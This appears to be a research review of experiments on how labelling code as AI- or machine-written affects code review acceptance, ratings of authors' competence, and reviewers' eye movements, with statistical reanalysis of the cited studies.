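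At least some students noticed the label and believed it. In a questionnaire after the scan, only four of the 37 said they would consider whether a person or a machine had made a change. But when asked to compare the two, students described the changes labelled as machine-written as worse 23 times and better 8 times. One found code with that label "more confusing and harder to read", although a person had written it.

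The experiment dates from a time when a machine author meant an unfamiliar tool working alone. Its reviewers were students who had 25 seconds per change, and its human labels were faces, which carry more information than a line such as "AI was used". An eye-tracking experiment by Bertram and colleagues found no significant difference in acceptance. Experiments that explicitly mention AI or LLMs are more relevant to current AI labels.

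### Accepting a suggested revision

Singh, Sovrano, Hellendoorn and Bacchelli ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. On GitHub, people in a code review can suggest an edit to a few lines, which others can accept with a single action. The researchers suspected that reviewers would rely more on these suggestions, and check them less, when the code was complex. They also wanted to know whether this depended on who had supposedly written the suggestion.

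Each of the 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected one proposed revision. The revision was correct or incorrect and was labelled as human or AI, and the code was simple or complex.

Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. There was no statistically supported evidence that the label affected their decisions or changed the effect of complexity.

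The study's abstract gives no acceptance rates for the two labels, but the number of participants limits how small an effect the experiment could reliably detect. The table below shows the smallest effect it would have had an 80% chance of detecting, assuming equal groups, an incorrect revision for half the participants, and an acceptance rate near 50%.

| Comparison | Participants per group | Detectable effect |
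|---|---|---|
| AI or human label, all revisions | about 192 | 14 points |
| AI or human label, incorrect revisions only | about 96 | 20 points |
| Label effect in complex or simple code, all revisions | about 96 | 29 points |
| Label effect in complex or simple code, incorrect revisions only | about 48 | 40 points |

If participants accepted closer to 20% or 80% of the revisions, the smallest detectable effect would be about a fifth smaller. Even then, the AI label would have had to change acceptance of incorrect revisions by about 16 percentage points for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting the change.

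Smaller effects could still matter. If an AI label cut over-compliance by ten percentage points, reviewers would accept ten fewer of every hundred incorrect revisions. Under the assumptions in the table, the experiment would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting this. The result is good evidence against a very large label effect on buggy code, but it doesn't rule out a useful improvement or a harmful increase in over-reliance. The evidence that the label has the same effect in simple and complex code is even weaker.

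The experiment also doesn't show that complexity matters more than the label. If complexity raised over-compliance by 15 points and the AI label lowered it by 10, an experiment of this size could easily find the first effect significant and miss the second. To show that one is larger, the researchers would have to compare the two effects directly.

Scoring decisions only as right or wrong can also hide a label effect. If distrust makes reviewers reject more incorrect revisions but also an equal number of additional correct ones, the overall share of right decisions stays the same. The effect then appears only when the rates of right decisions are calculated separately for correct and incorrect revisions, each based on about half the participants.

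This experiment has limited precision, but it provides the most direct evidence on whether an AI label changes human acceptance of buggy code. However, accepting a suggested revision is a smaller commitment than merging a pull request. The suggestion answers a comment that a reviewer has already made, so there is already a reason to change the code, and people can keep reviewing the pull request after the edit is added. A merge puts all the changes into the shared code, and the reviewer has to judge how they fit together and whether they belong in the project at all.

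### Switching patches after learning the source

Iannone and colleagues found a clearer effect with a different kind of decision. Their analysis included 93 people, 79 of them master's students and the other 14 employees of three software and security companies. Participants chose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities in Java programs. Two LLMs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote all the patches. Every patch passed the relevant tests, and the researchers checked by hand that it could fix the vulnerability without changing the program's intended behaviour.

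After each choice, participants learned the supposed source of each patch and could change their choice. The questionnaire attributed the chosen patch to the human in two of the four rounds and to the LLM in the other two.

| Participants | Switched when their choice was labelled human | Switched when their choice was labelled LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) |
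| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| All | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The difference among all participants was statistically significant (p = 0.004 after correction for three tests). The 44 switches were made by 38 different participants, so the difference did not come from a few people who switched every time.

The label still did not change most choices. The experiment put the human label on exactly half of the patches that participants first chose. After being allowed to switch, participants chose the human-labelled patch in 206 of 372 cases (55%), so the labels moved the overall split by about five percentage points.

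All of the difference came from the students. But the professionals made only 28 choices under each label, so their result is very imprecise. A rough 95% interval for their difference extends about 13 points in either direction, which just includes the students' 12.7-point gap. A direct comparison of the two groups would not be significant. The professionals may have cared less about the source, but 14 people are too few to establish that.

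Nearly three-quarters of participants' explanations for their final choice did not comment on the source. Participants who did comment on it were more likely to switch. This could mean that paying attention to the label leads people to switch, but people who switched because of the label also had more reason to mention it.

The order of the steps makes it hard to estimate how large the effect would be in ordinary review. Participants had already rated both patches and explained their choice before they saw the labels, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. But they had to choose again immediately after learning the source, which may have suggested that the source should matter. In a normal pull request, reviewers can usually see the label from the start, and nobody asks them for a second decision.

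Both patches were acceptable, so switching between them did not harm security. The experiment shows that a label can change which of two acceptable patches people prefer, but not whether an LLM label makes them better at rejecting faulty code.

### Why the results differ

The results of Huang and colleagues and Singh and colleagues are compatible, although Rahman and colleagues, who discuss the two experiments together, call the evidence on labels mixed. Suppose an AI label lowers acceptance from 82% to 78%, about the gap between the human and machine labels in the brain-scanner study. An experiment with 385 participants making one decision each would have only about a one-in-six chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would require nearly 1,600 participants per label.

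There may also be real differences between the experiments, which varied in several ways at once.

| | Huang and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Iannone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 37 students | 385 participants | 79 students, 14 professionals |
| Machine label | automated repair tool | AI | LLM |
| Decision | accept or reject a tiny pull request | accept or reject a suggested revision | keep or switch a chosen patch |
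| Correct answer known | no | yes | both patches sound |
| Result | slightly lower acceptance for the machine label | no statistically supported label effect | more switching away from the LLM label |

One possible explanation is that people have become used to AI code. Machine-written patches were a novelty in 2020, but almost all the Microsoft engineers in Butler and colleagues' experiment used AI to generate code. Familiarity can't be the full explanation, though. The students in Iannone and colleagues' experiment still moved away from patches labelled as LLM-written, even though their sessions ran between May 2025 and January 2026, when LLM coding tools were already common.

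Programmers' experience may also help explain the mixed results, but its effect differs between studies. The inexperienced programmers in Ryan and colleagues' study trusted automated repairs more than human ones, while Alarcon and colleagues found the reverse among experienced programmers. In Iannone and colleagues' experiment, however, it was the students who avoided code labelled as machine-written. Students in 2019 had probably heard little about repair tools, while students in 2025 may have seen LLMs make mistakes in their own coursework. This might explain the difference, but none of the experiments tested it.

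Time pressure could make a label more influential, because a reviewer who can't check the code thoroughly has to rely on something else. Students in the scanner had 25 seconds and saw the author before the code. Singh and colleagues tested a related idea by making the code more complex, which also makes a thorough check harder. Complexity led people to accept more incorrect revisions, but the experiment found no clear evidence that it made the label matter more. This is only weak evidence against the time-pressure explanation, because the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, and complex code is not the same as a short deadline.

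The word "machine" also covers tools that are used in different ways. No colleague is responsible for a pull request that a repair tool submits by itself, whereas an AI suggestion inside a review may seem like another tool the people involved are using. Iannone and colleagues cite earlier work by Papotti and colleagues in which reviewers were more willing to accept patches from a specialised security tool than from a general repair tool. If reputation matters, a label naming a trusted coding agent could have a different effect from one that only mentions AI.

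The type of decision may matter most, though probably not because of the size of the change. The pull requests in the scanner had fewer than three changed lines on average, so they may have been no bigger than a typical suggested revision. The consequences of rejection are a more important difference. In Iannone and colleagues' experiment, a participant who was unsure between two patches could use the label to choose one and still fix the vulnerability. A reviewer who rejects an ordinary pull request usually has no second patch, and has to ask for more work or leave the problem unfixed. The label may therefore influence merge decisions less than it influenced the students' choice between patches.

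## Does the label change how reviewers rate the code and its author?

In two large experiments, professional engineers rated identical code described as written with or without AI help. Neither research team detected an effect of the AI label on ratings of the code. Engineers at a large Chinese technology company thought less of authors who had supposedly used AI, but engineers at Microsoft did not. Neither team asked the engineers whether they would merge the code.

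### Lower competence ratings at a Chinese company

In their working paper *Competence Penalty Is a Barrier to the Adoption of New Technology* (2025), Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu investigated why so few engineers at one company used its AI coding assistant. The company had installed the assistant on every work device and promoted it for a year. By the end of that year, only 41% of 28,698 engineers had used it at least once, according to Çıtak's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025). The researchers suspected that engineers avoided the assistant because they thought using it would make them look less capable.

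In one experiment, 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code, described as written by a man or a woman, with or without AI assistance. Each engineer saw one of the four descriptions. On an 11-point scale, the author's average competence rating was 6.80 without AI and 6.18 with it, which is 9% lower. The difference was 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's d = −0.31). A standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average.

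Ratings of the code hardly differed between the two conditions, averaging 7.02 and 6.90, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.265). That p-value implies that the AI label is unlikely to have lowered the code's rating by more than about a third of a point. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) reported that reviewers rated the code 9% worse, but *Research* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues' own summary of the experiment, gives 9% as the fall in the engineer's competence rating.

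The fall was larger for women. Çıtak gives the overall averages and the size of each fall, and the four group averages follow from these if the groups were the same size.

| Author | Competence without AI | Competence with AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 6.98 | 6.57 | 0.41 (6%) |
| Woman | 6.63 | 5.80 | 0.83 (13%) |

Reviewers thus rated a man who had used AI about as highly as a woman who had written the same code without it. It is less certain that using AI lowers women's ratings more than men's. By a rough calculation from the published figures, women's ratings fell 0.42 points further, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.90, which just misses the usual standard for significance. By the same calculation, the fall for men was probably real, at between 0.07 and 0.75 points. Gai nevertheless told HR Reporter (*‘Competence penalty’*) that male engineers were not penalised for using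 AI, which does not fit the reported 0.41-point fall.

There are reasons to expect a gender difference. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* argues that people may see AI as a way for members of stereotyped groups to hide a lack of competence, but as normal when others use it. Reviewers in the experiment credited women with 35% of the AI-assisted work and men with 40%. Adjusting for this did not remove the gender difference in competence ratings. But the pattern may not hold in other fields. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated fictitious advertisements for family doctors, and the penalty for using AI was largely the same regardless of the doctor's demographics.

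The reviewer's own use of AI made a bigger difference. Engineers who had not adopted AI rated AI users 0.90 points lower, while adopters showed no significant change. Butler and colleagues report effect sizes of d = −0.46 for non-adopters and d = −0.02 for adopters. The difference between the two groups is probably too large to be chance. Male non-adopters reacted most severely, rating women 1.79 points lower for using AI. That figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from a small part of the sample, and the most extreme of several subgroup results often overstates the real effect.

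### No detectable AI penalty at Microsoft

Butler and colleagues ran their experiment in October and November 2025. In total, 447 engineers each reviewed four snippets, which gave 1,788 reviews. Every reviewer saw each combination of the author's job title (Level 1 Engineer or Principal Engineer) and AI use once.

Three of the four snippets came from earlier code review experiments and contained four, two and two seeded bugs. The fourth, a tic-tac-toe program, had no seeded bugs and was the only one an AI had actually written. Butler and colleagues counted the comments reviewers left, but not how many of the bugs they found. Comments can also ask questions or suggest better variable names, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label made reviewers better at telling good code from bad.

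Comments were optional at first, but some reviewers left none even on buggy snippets, so partway through the researchers began requiring at least one. This rule covered 45% of the reviews and makes the raw comment counts harder to interpret, since a reviewer with nothing to say still had to write something.

The researchers combined ratings of the code's quality, readability and security into a single score. For the author's competence, they combined a rating of coding ability with agreement that the author was "competent", "skillful" and "masterful". They based these adjectives on Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Before averaging the items, they standardized each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

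They then fitted a mixed-effects model, which allows for the fact that some reviewers are more generous than others. In simplified notation, the score that reviewer $i$ gives snippet $j$ is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S_{ij} + \beta_2 A_{ij} + \beta_3 S_{ij}A_{ij} + \gamma_j + \delta R_i + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

$S$ is 1 for a Principal Engineer and 0 for a Level 1 Engineer, and $A$ is 1 if the commit message disclosed AI use and 0 if it denied it. The term $\gamma_j$ adjusts for how good each snippet is, $\delta R_i$ for whether the reviewer had to leave a comment, and $u_i$ for how generously the reviewer rates in general. The unexplained remainder is $\varepsilon_{ij}$. Without $u_i$, the model would treat four ratings from one generous reviewer as if they came from four unrelated people.

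The AI label's estimated effect on competence ratings, $\beta_2$, was −0.034 (95% interval −0.130 to +0.061). This estimate applies only to Level 1 authors because the model also includes the combined term $\beta_3$. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed for Principal Engineers. They also detected no effect of the AI label on the code ratings, perceived laziness, hiring recommendations or number of comments. Leaving out the tic-tac-toe program made no difference.

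On the same scale, the fall in the Chinese experiment would be about −0.28, well outside the Microsoft interval. The interval still includes a penalty a little under half that size. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, but they report defining their main scores before running it.

| | Gai, Hou and Tu | Butler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,026 engineers, Chinese company | 447 engineers, Microsoft |
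| Labels seen by each reviewer | one | both |
| What else varied | author's gender | author's job title |
| Effect on competence rating | d = −0.31 | none detected |
| Effect on code rating | none detected | none detected |
| Merge decision | not measured | not measured |

### The effect of the author's job title

The same Microsoft engineers did respond to the author's job title. A Principal title raised the competence score by 0.178 and the code score by 0.148. Reviewers rated identical code lower for quality, readability and security when a Level 1 Engineer had supposedly written it. They also thought junior authors were more likely to give up easily. Senior reviewers did not favour senior authors significantly more than junior reviewers did, so loyalty to one's own rank is an unlikely explanation.

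Butler and colleagues suggest that reviewers relied on rank because they lacked other information. The reviewers knew only each author's title, name and photo, and the statement about AI, whereas in a team they would usually also know the author's earlier work. The researchers contrast their result with an eye-tracking experiment by Yabesi and colleagues, in which the author's seniority did not affect how university students judged the code. Students have spent less time in organisations where rank matters, which may explain the difference.

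They also compared their result with an earlier study of more than two million code reviews at Google. Senior authors there had about 62% lower odds of meeting strong resistance from reviewers than junior authors did, which is an odds ratio of 0.38. A standard formula converts this to standard deviations:

$$\ln(0.38) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi} \approx -0.53.$$

The experimental effect of 0.178 is about a third of 0.53, so bias against identical code could account for roughly a third of the difference at Google. The rest would come from things such as the code and the tasks. Butler and colleagues treat this only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because a competence rating and resistance to a change are different outcomes.

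The effect of the author's title also shows that information about the author could sway reviewers in this experiment. It doesn't show that an AI penalty would have appeared too if there had been one, because the title was much harder to miss. Reviewers saw the author's role before each review and again in a header that stayed on the screen, while the AI disclosure was one sentence in the commit message. After each review, they also had to state the author's level before they rated the code, which may have strengthened the title's effect. They were not asked whether the author had used AI, but the question about level referred them back to the commit message, where some may have noticed the AI disclosure.

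### Does the penalty fade where AI use is normal?

Butler and colleagues' preferred explanation is that AI use was ordinary at Microsoft. Of their participants, 97.8% used AI to generate code, and more than half did so "often" or "always". When nearly everyone uses a tool, you can learn little about a person from the fact that they use it. *Inspired or entitled?*, a paper on how people respond to co-workers' AI-assisted performance, makes this point about workplaces in general.

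The best evidence for the explanation comes from the adopters in the Chinese experiment, who did not mark AI users down. If that pattern held everywhere, a company's average penalty would depend on how many non-adopters it had. With 2.2% non-adopters, as at Microsoft, the expected effect would be

$$0.022 \times (-0.46) + 0.978 \times (-0.02) \approx -0.03,$$

which is almost exactly what Butler and colleagues found. The match is less impressive than it looks, because any explanation that predicts almost no penalty would fit as well.

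The adopter result also has weaknesses. The published averages imply that only about a third of the reviewers were adopters. With so few, the data are compatible with a penalty of around d = −0.2 among them. Engineers also chose whether to adopt the tool. Using AI may have made them more tolerant of other users, but engineers who already looked down on AI users may have been less willing to adopt it. If so, getting the remaining engineers to use AI would not necessarily change their opinion of colleagues who do. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving randomly chosen engineers early access to a tool and measuring the penalty some months later.

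In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found a similar split in a hiring task where participants had a financial stake in choosing well. People who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire someone who did. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, the penalty also disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI. Programming seems to be such a job, although the engineers in China still penalised AI users.

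The main evidence against the explanation comes from outside software. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on tasks ranging from communications to analytics and art. In each, disclosing AI use lowered trust in the person who disclosed it. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading.

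When Schilke and Reimann pooled their experiments, the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not vanish. Reimann told Ober that people who used AI frequently showed it too, so personal experience of AI is probably not enough to remove the penalty. The family doctor experiment supports this, since younger participants, who are probably more used to AI, penalised its use more strongly than older ones.

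These experiments do not directly contradict the Microsoft result. Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person, often when the evaluator had little chance to check the work, whereas a code reviewer can read the code. Individual habits also differ from workplace norms, since a frequent AI user may work among people who disapprove of it. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann leave open whether the penalty will fade, and suggest that a workplace where AI use is normal and accepted could soften it.

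An experiment by the software company Atlassian supports this distinction. In spring 2026, it asked 961 US office workers to rate a colleague from an email summarising a business proposal. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project if a note disclosed AI use, according to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*. In a separate Atlassian survey, 94% of US office workers said they used AI at work. That is close to the figure at Microsoft, so widespread use alone can't explain why the Microsoft engineers showed no penalty.

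The AI user's reputation for laziness almost disappeared among workers who said their team celebrated AI use, and these workers rated AI users as more efficient than colleagues who had not mentioned AI. Atlassian did not assign people to teams at random, and people who like AI may be more likely both to describe their team this way and to think well of AI users. Reactions to an email are also weak evidence of how people react to code. Still, the result suggests that approval of AI matters more than how many people use it. Engineers at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, might well expect such approval.

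As another sign of a relaxed culture, Butler and colleagues report that their engineers rated their comfort with disclosing AI use for coding at 6.17 out of 7 on average. That comfort is weak evidence that disclosure is safe, because people can misjudge how colleagues will see them. Gai, Hou and Tu asked 919 engineers whether they agreed that their manager would think less of their coding ability for using AI. Agreement averaged only 1.96 out of 7 for women and 1.75 for men, so most expected little or no penalty from their manager. Yet reviewers at the same company gave AI users lower competence ratings.

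### Other explanations for the different results

The Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the AI disclosure. The only evidence that they did is indirect. In the optional feedback described earlier, about 12% of the responses about AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 3% of the others. Most reviews had no written feedback, and people can notice a label without mentioning it, so the share who noticed could be far higher. If everyone who noticed the disclosure penalised the author as heavily as the engineers in China did on average, and everyone else ignored it, the overall effect would still lie within Butler and colleagues' interval if fewer than about 46% noticed. So low a share is less likely because the disclosure took up much of a short commit message, but the study had no manipulation check to rule it out.

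Reviewers may also have noticed the label and doubted it. In a company where almost everyone generates code with AI, "No AI was used in generating the code" is an unusual claim. An engineer who assumed that all four authors had used AI to some extent would rate them alike. The similar ratings would still result from AI use being normal there, but the experiment would have barely changed what reviewers believed.

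Differences in design could also have contributed. The Microsoft engineers saw both labels and may have deliberately treated the authors equally, whereas each engineer in China saw only one author. Gai, Hou and Tu also identified authors as men or women, whereas Butler and colleagues used a gender-neutral picture and names such as Pat and Skylar. If the penalty is larger for women, it might be smaller when reviewers don't know the author's gender. But even the smaller fall for men in the Chinese experiment would be about −0.19 on the Microsoft scale, outside the interval.

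Butler and colleagues also consider the difference between using AI as a tool and letting it work alone. This may help explain why their result differs from that of Huang and colleagues, whose reviewers believed a machine had written the patch by itself. It can't explain why their result differs from that of the Chinese experiment, because the label there also described a human engineer with AI assistance.

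Some indirect evidence suggests that the distinction between AI assistance and AI authorship matters. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had language models review 150 research papers under different statements about AI use. No model gave significantly lower ratings when the statement disclosed AI help with writing, code or research, but all of them gave lower ratings when it named an AI as the author, by 0.22 to 4.12 points on a 0–10 scale. People may respond differently, and a research paper is not a code change, but the result is a reason to doubt that the Microsoft finding applies to pull requests from autonomous agents.

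Reviewers' reactions could also depend on who reveals the AI use. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when someone else exposed it than when the user disclosed it. The Microsoft authors had apparently disclosed their AI use in their own commit messages. A reviewer who finds signs of an AI agent that the author never mentioned might react more harshly.

### Why a lower opinion of the author may not block the code

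Good code is evidence of a programmer's skill only if the programmer wrote it. When reviewers in the Chinese experiment believed that AI had helped, they credited the engineer with 40% of the work or less. They could therefore think the code was just as good but treat it as weaker evidence of the engineer's skill. The technology executive Tamay Besiroglu told LeadDev that the lower competence ratings were not unreasonable, and compared them to giving someone less credit for an elegant proof if an AI model produced it.

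That argument explains why competence ratings could fall while code ratings stayed the same, but not why adopters gave AI users as much credit as anyone else. Adopters may have thought that getting good code out of an AI takes skill. The argument also doesn't explain why reviewers would penalise women more than men for using the same tool.

Whether a lower opinion of the author affects merging depends on how much the reviewer relies on it. As a simple model, suppose the reviewer's final estimate of the code is

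$$\hat{q} = w\,x + (1-w)\,m,$$

where $x$ is the impression from reading the code, $m$ is the quality the reviewer expects from this author, and $w$ is the weight on the reading, between 0 and 1. The reviewer merges the change if $\hat{q}$ is above some cut-off. Now suppose an AI label lowers $m$ by 0.3 standard deviations, and reviewers would otherwise merge 80% of changes. If they rely mostly on their own reading, with $w = 0.8$, the merge rate falls to about 78%. If they only skim the code, with $w = 0.3$, it falls to about 74%.

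The same penalty could therefore have little effect on a short change that a reviewer can check line by line, but a larger effect on a long change that nobody has time to read properly. Participants in both experiments rated code they had just been asked to review, which probably made them rely on the code more than a busy reviewer would.

The code ratings also don't rule out an effect on merging. The data from the Chinese experiment are consistent with a fall of up to about a third of a point, or roughly 0.19 standard deviations. If reviewers merged whatever they rated above a fixed cut-off, a fall of that size would reduce an 80% merge rate to about 74%, which a team that handles thousands of pull requests would notice.

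A reviewer who rates a change highly may still hesitate to merge it if nobody can answer for it. Besiroglu was also concerned that engineers who use AI may not fully understand what they submit, which would make it harder for them to answer a reviewer's questions. In both experiments, the code's authors were fictional and could not reply to reviewers.

Research on hiring suggests that talking with a programmer can affect how evaluators rate their code. In *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2025) studied 60,000 mock interviews for software engineers. They found that women received lower ratings for code quality than men, even after controlling for an objective measure of it. There was no gender gap when evaluators judged the work without live interaction, whether or not they knew who had written it. If AI labels work in a similar way, reviewers might rate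 a labelled snippet fairly in an experiment but still treat its author differently when discussing the change.

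## Does the label change how carefully people read the code?

An AI label can make people look at code longer, but nobody has shown that reviewers find more faults as a result. Most of the evidence comes from eye tracking.

### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker estimates where on a screen a person is looking, usually at least 60 times a second. When people read code, their eyes stop on one spot, then jump to another. The stops are called fixations, and Khojah and colleagues count any that lasts more than 200 milliseconds. The jumps are called saccades. People take in most of what they read during fixations and process very little during saccades.

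Researchers divide the screen into areas of interest, such as a single function, and add up the fixations in each one to measure how long someone looked at that code. A reviewer who looks at a function for 40 seconds instead of 25 has given it more attention, although they may have spent the extra time confused or thinking about something else.

Saccade length is harder to interpret. Khojah and colleagues take short jumps as a sign of thorough, line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, expected short jumps from reviewers who distrusted the code and searched it inefficiently. Long jumps can also reflect skill. Hauser, Grabinger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Eye Movements in C++*, draw on research into how radiologists read scans, which predicts that experts make longer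 jumps and need less viewing time. In their own experiment with 34 people, more experienced programmers were more likely to find the errors (a correlation of 0.62), but the researchers did not analyse saccade length.

Average saccade length also combines eye movements from different stages of a review. Hauser and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewers looked at about 73% of the code in the first 30% of the review, then examined parts of it in more detail. A label could change how reviewers read in the second stage without changing the average much.

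### Longer looks at LLM-labelled code

Khojah and colleagues recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations in two European countries. Most were software developers, and on average they had worked in the industry for seven years. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file. Seven segments of these files, between 2 and 25 lines long, had an LLM label for half of the participants and no label for the other half.

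Before they began, participants were told that they were working for a company that allowed developers to generate code with an internal chatbot, CodeForgeAI, if they labelled the result. Participants could therefore assume that unlabelled code came from a person. They also learned that the session would include AI-generated code, which may have made them look out for the labels.

The researchers modelled total fixation time on each segment with a gamma distribution, which suits measurements that are always positive and sometimes very large. The label raised the logarithm of the expected time by 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.56. As a ratio, this is

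$$e^{0.33} \approx 1.39,$$

or about 39% more time on the same code. The interval runs from about 9% to 75% more. The model also allows the effect to differ between segments, so 39% is not the increase for each one.

The label added about 5 seconds to the roughly 15 seconds that reviewers spent looking at one six-line segment. On the longest segment, which had 25 lines, it added 15 seconds, an increase of 60%. It made no meaningful difference to how long they looked at very short code.

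Khojah and colleagues conclude that the label's effect grows with the complexity of the code. One participant, a game developer, gave a possible explanation. They would assume a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but would find the same complexity suspicious in an AI-written function. The statistical evidence for this pattern is limited. The estimates for individual code segments are imprecise. Because the study used only seven segments and did not vary complexity separately from their other features, it is hard to know whether complexity, length or something else made the label matter more.

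The label did not detectably change saccade length, the distance the eye jumps between fixations. The estimate was 0.01 on the log scale, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so the data are compatible with anything from jumps about 7% shorter to jumps about 11% longer. In most segments the difference was 2 or 3 pixels, compared with a typical jump of 85 to 110 pixels. The two shortest segments showed larger differences of 20 to 25 pixels, about the width of a word, but in opposite directions.

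Khojah and colleagues conclude from these results that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. This conclusion relies heavily on saccade length as a measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a function line by line twice makes eye jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but has checked it more thoroughly. The result shows that reviewers did not switch to finer-grained reading, but their extra time may still have been useful.

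Reviewers may also have taken the extra time from other code. They had at most ten minutes per file, and the researchers analysed fixation time only on the seven segments. If a label on 25 lines leads someone to hurry through the other 50, the review as a whole may be no better. This possible trade-off matters to projects that label only some of their code.

### What reviewers said they did

In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said that the label had not changed their approach. One software engineer soon decided that "it's all code" and that all of it needed the same careful review. Khojah and colleagues argue that these participants still gave the labelled code extra attention without intending to.

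The published statistics don't test this directly, because they give the label's effect for all 32 participants together. If the other 12 had produced all the extra fixation time, the overall average would still have risen. The two findings can also both be true, because a reviewer can apply the same standards to two pieces of code and take longer over one of them.

The other 12 participants said they had changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected few logical errors and concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the code, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. One software developer worried that an LLM's logical mistakes could pass automated tests.

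These differences could affect which faults reviewers find without changing how long they look. A reviewer who trusts AI might spend an extra 15 seconds on variable names and miss a wrong condition, while a sceptical reviewer might spend those 15 seconds checking it. The researchers found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguished the 12 participants who changed their criteria from the 20 who did not, so eye tracking may be unable to detect this kind of change.

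The paper does not report whether participants approved each file, commented or requested changes, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the label affects merging. The researchers also told participants that their performance would not be assessed, which may have made them less determined to find every fault.

Publishing the approval rates would help, but would not show whether the label improved reviewers' judgement. All four files contained seeded bugs, so fewer approvals under the label could mean either that reviewers were better at telling buggy code from sound code or that they were stricter with all code.

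### The prompt as part of the label

Of the 14 participants who used the prompt in Khojah and colleagues' label, five treated it as a requirement and checked whether the code did what the prompt asked. Seven treated it as documentation that helped them understand the code, and two did both.

In the gaze recordings, an engineer who treated the prompt as a requirement looked back and forth between it and the code, while a security engineer who treated it as documentation read the prompt first and then inspected the code. In one segment, the prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to kelvin, but the description inside the function mentioned Fahrenheit. The function's name also included "kelvin", so reviewers could have spotted the mistake without the prompt, but the prompt gave them a second statement of what the code should do.

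Reading the header probably does not account for the extra fixation time, because the researchers' line counts for the segments appear to cover only the code. But reviewers look at the code again each time they check it against the prompt, and they might do the same when checking a colleague's code against a written request.

If the prompt explained the whole 39% average increase in time spent looking at labelled code, and only the 14 participants who reported using it looked for longer, their time would have had to rise by roughly 89% on average. That seems high, so the prompt may not be the full explanation. But at the lower end of the interval, where the group's average increase is 9%, their time would have had to rise by only about 21%. Other participants may also have glanced at the prompt without counting that as using it.

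Researchers could separate the two influences by showing the AI label with and without a prompt, and by giving some of the human-labelled code an equivalent task description. Until someone does this, the 39% estimate applies to a highlighted label with a prompt, and a simple co-author line may have a smaller effect. The prompt itself could also affect the decision. One participant criticised the prompt as unclear, and another asked whether the author had intended the code that the AI produced. A reviewer with such doubts might request changes even if they had no objection to AI-written code.

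### Attention to tests instead of code

Before LLM coding tools became common, Bertram and colleagues found a different change in reading behaviour. Ten students reviewed six patches to jFreeChart, a large Java project for drawing charts. The researchers attributed three of each student's patches to the automated repair tool jGenProg and the other three to a human developer. Students had up to ten minutes per patch and could look through the whole project before accepting or rejecting it.

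Students spent almost the same time on machine-labelled patches (348 seconds on average) as on human-labelled ones (350 seconds). Saccade length was also similar, at about 102 and 104 pixels respectively. But with human-labelled patches, students spent more of their time on the relevant class and methods, while with machine-labelled patches they spent more of it on the unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves as it should).

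A repair tool's patch can pass the tests and still be wrong, so the students may have been checking what the tests left out. Or they may have trusted the patch because it passed. The gaze data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The statistical evidence for the overall shift in attention is also weaker than the paper suggests. Bertram and colleagues report an F statistic of 2.149 with 1 and 5 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.05. An F statistic of that size with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.2, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong. Separate comparisons of time spent on the code and time spent on the tests were statistically significant, but they come from only ten people.

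Students accepted 60% of the machine-labelled patches and 52% of the human-labelled ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.7). Their accuracy was 65% and 60%, respectively. If the 60 decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in acceptance would run from about 17 points lower to 33 points higher under the machine label. The results are therefore compatible with a substantial label effect in either direction.

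Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, found a similar pattern when they varied the author's supposed experience. Their 37 students distributed their attention differently across six jFreeChart patches, but their performance did not differ significantly. The researchers also marked patches as high or low priority. High-priority patches took more visual effort and were rated higher in quality, but priority did not significantly affect whether students accepted them.

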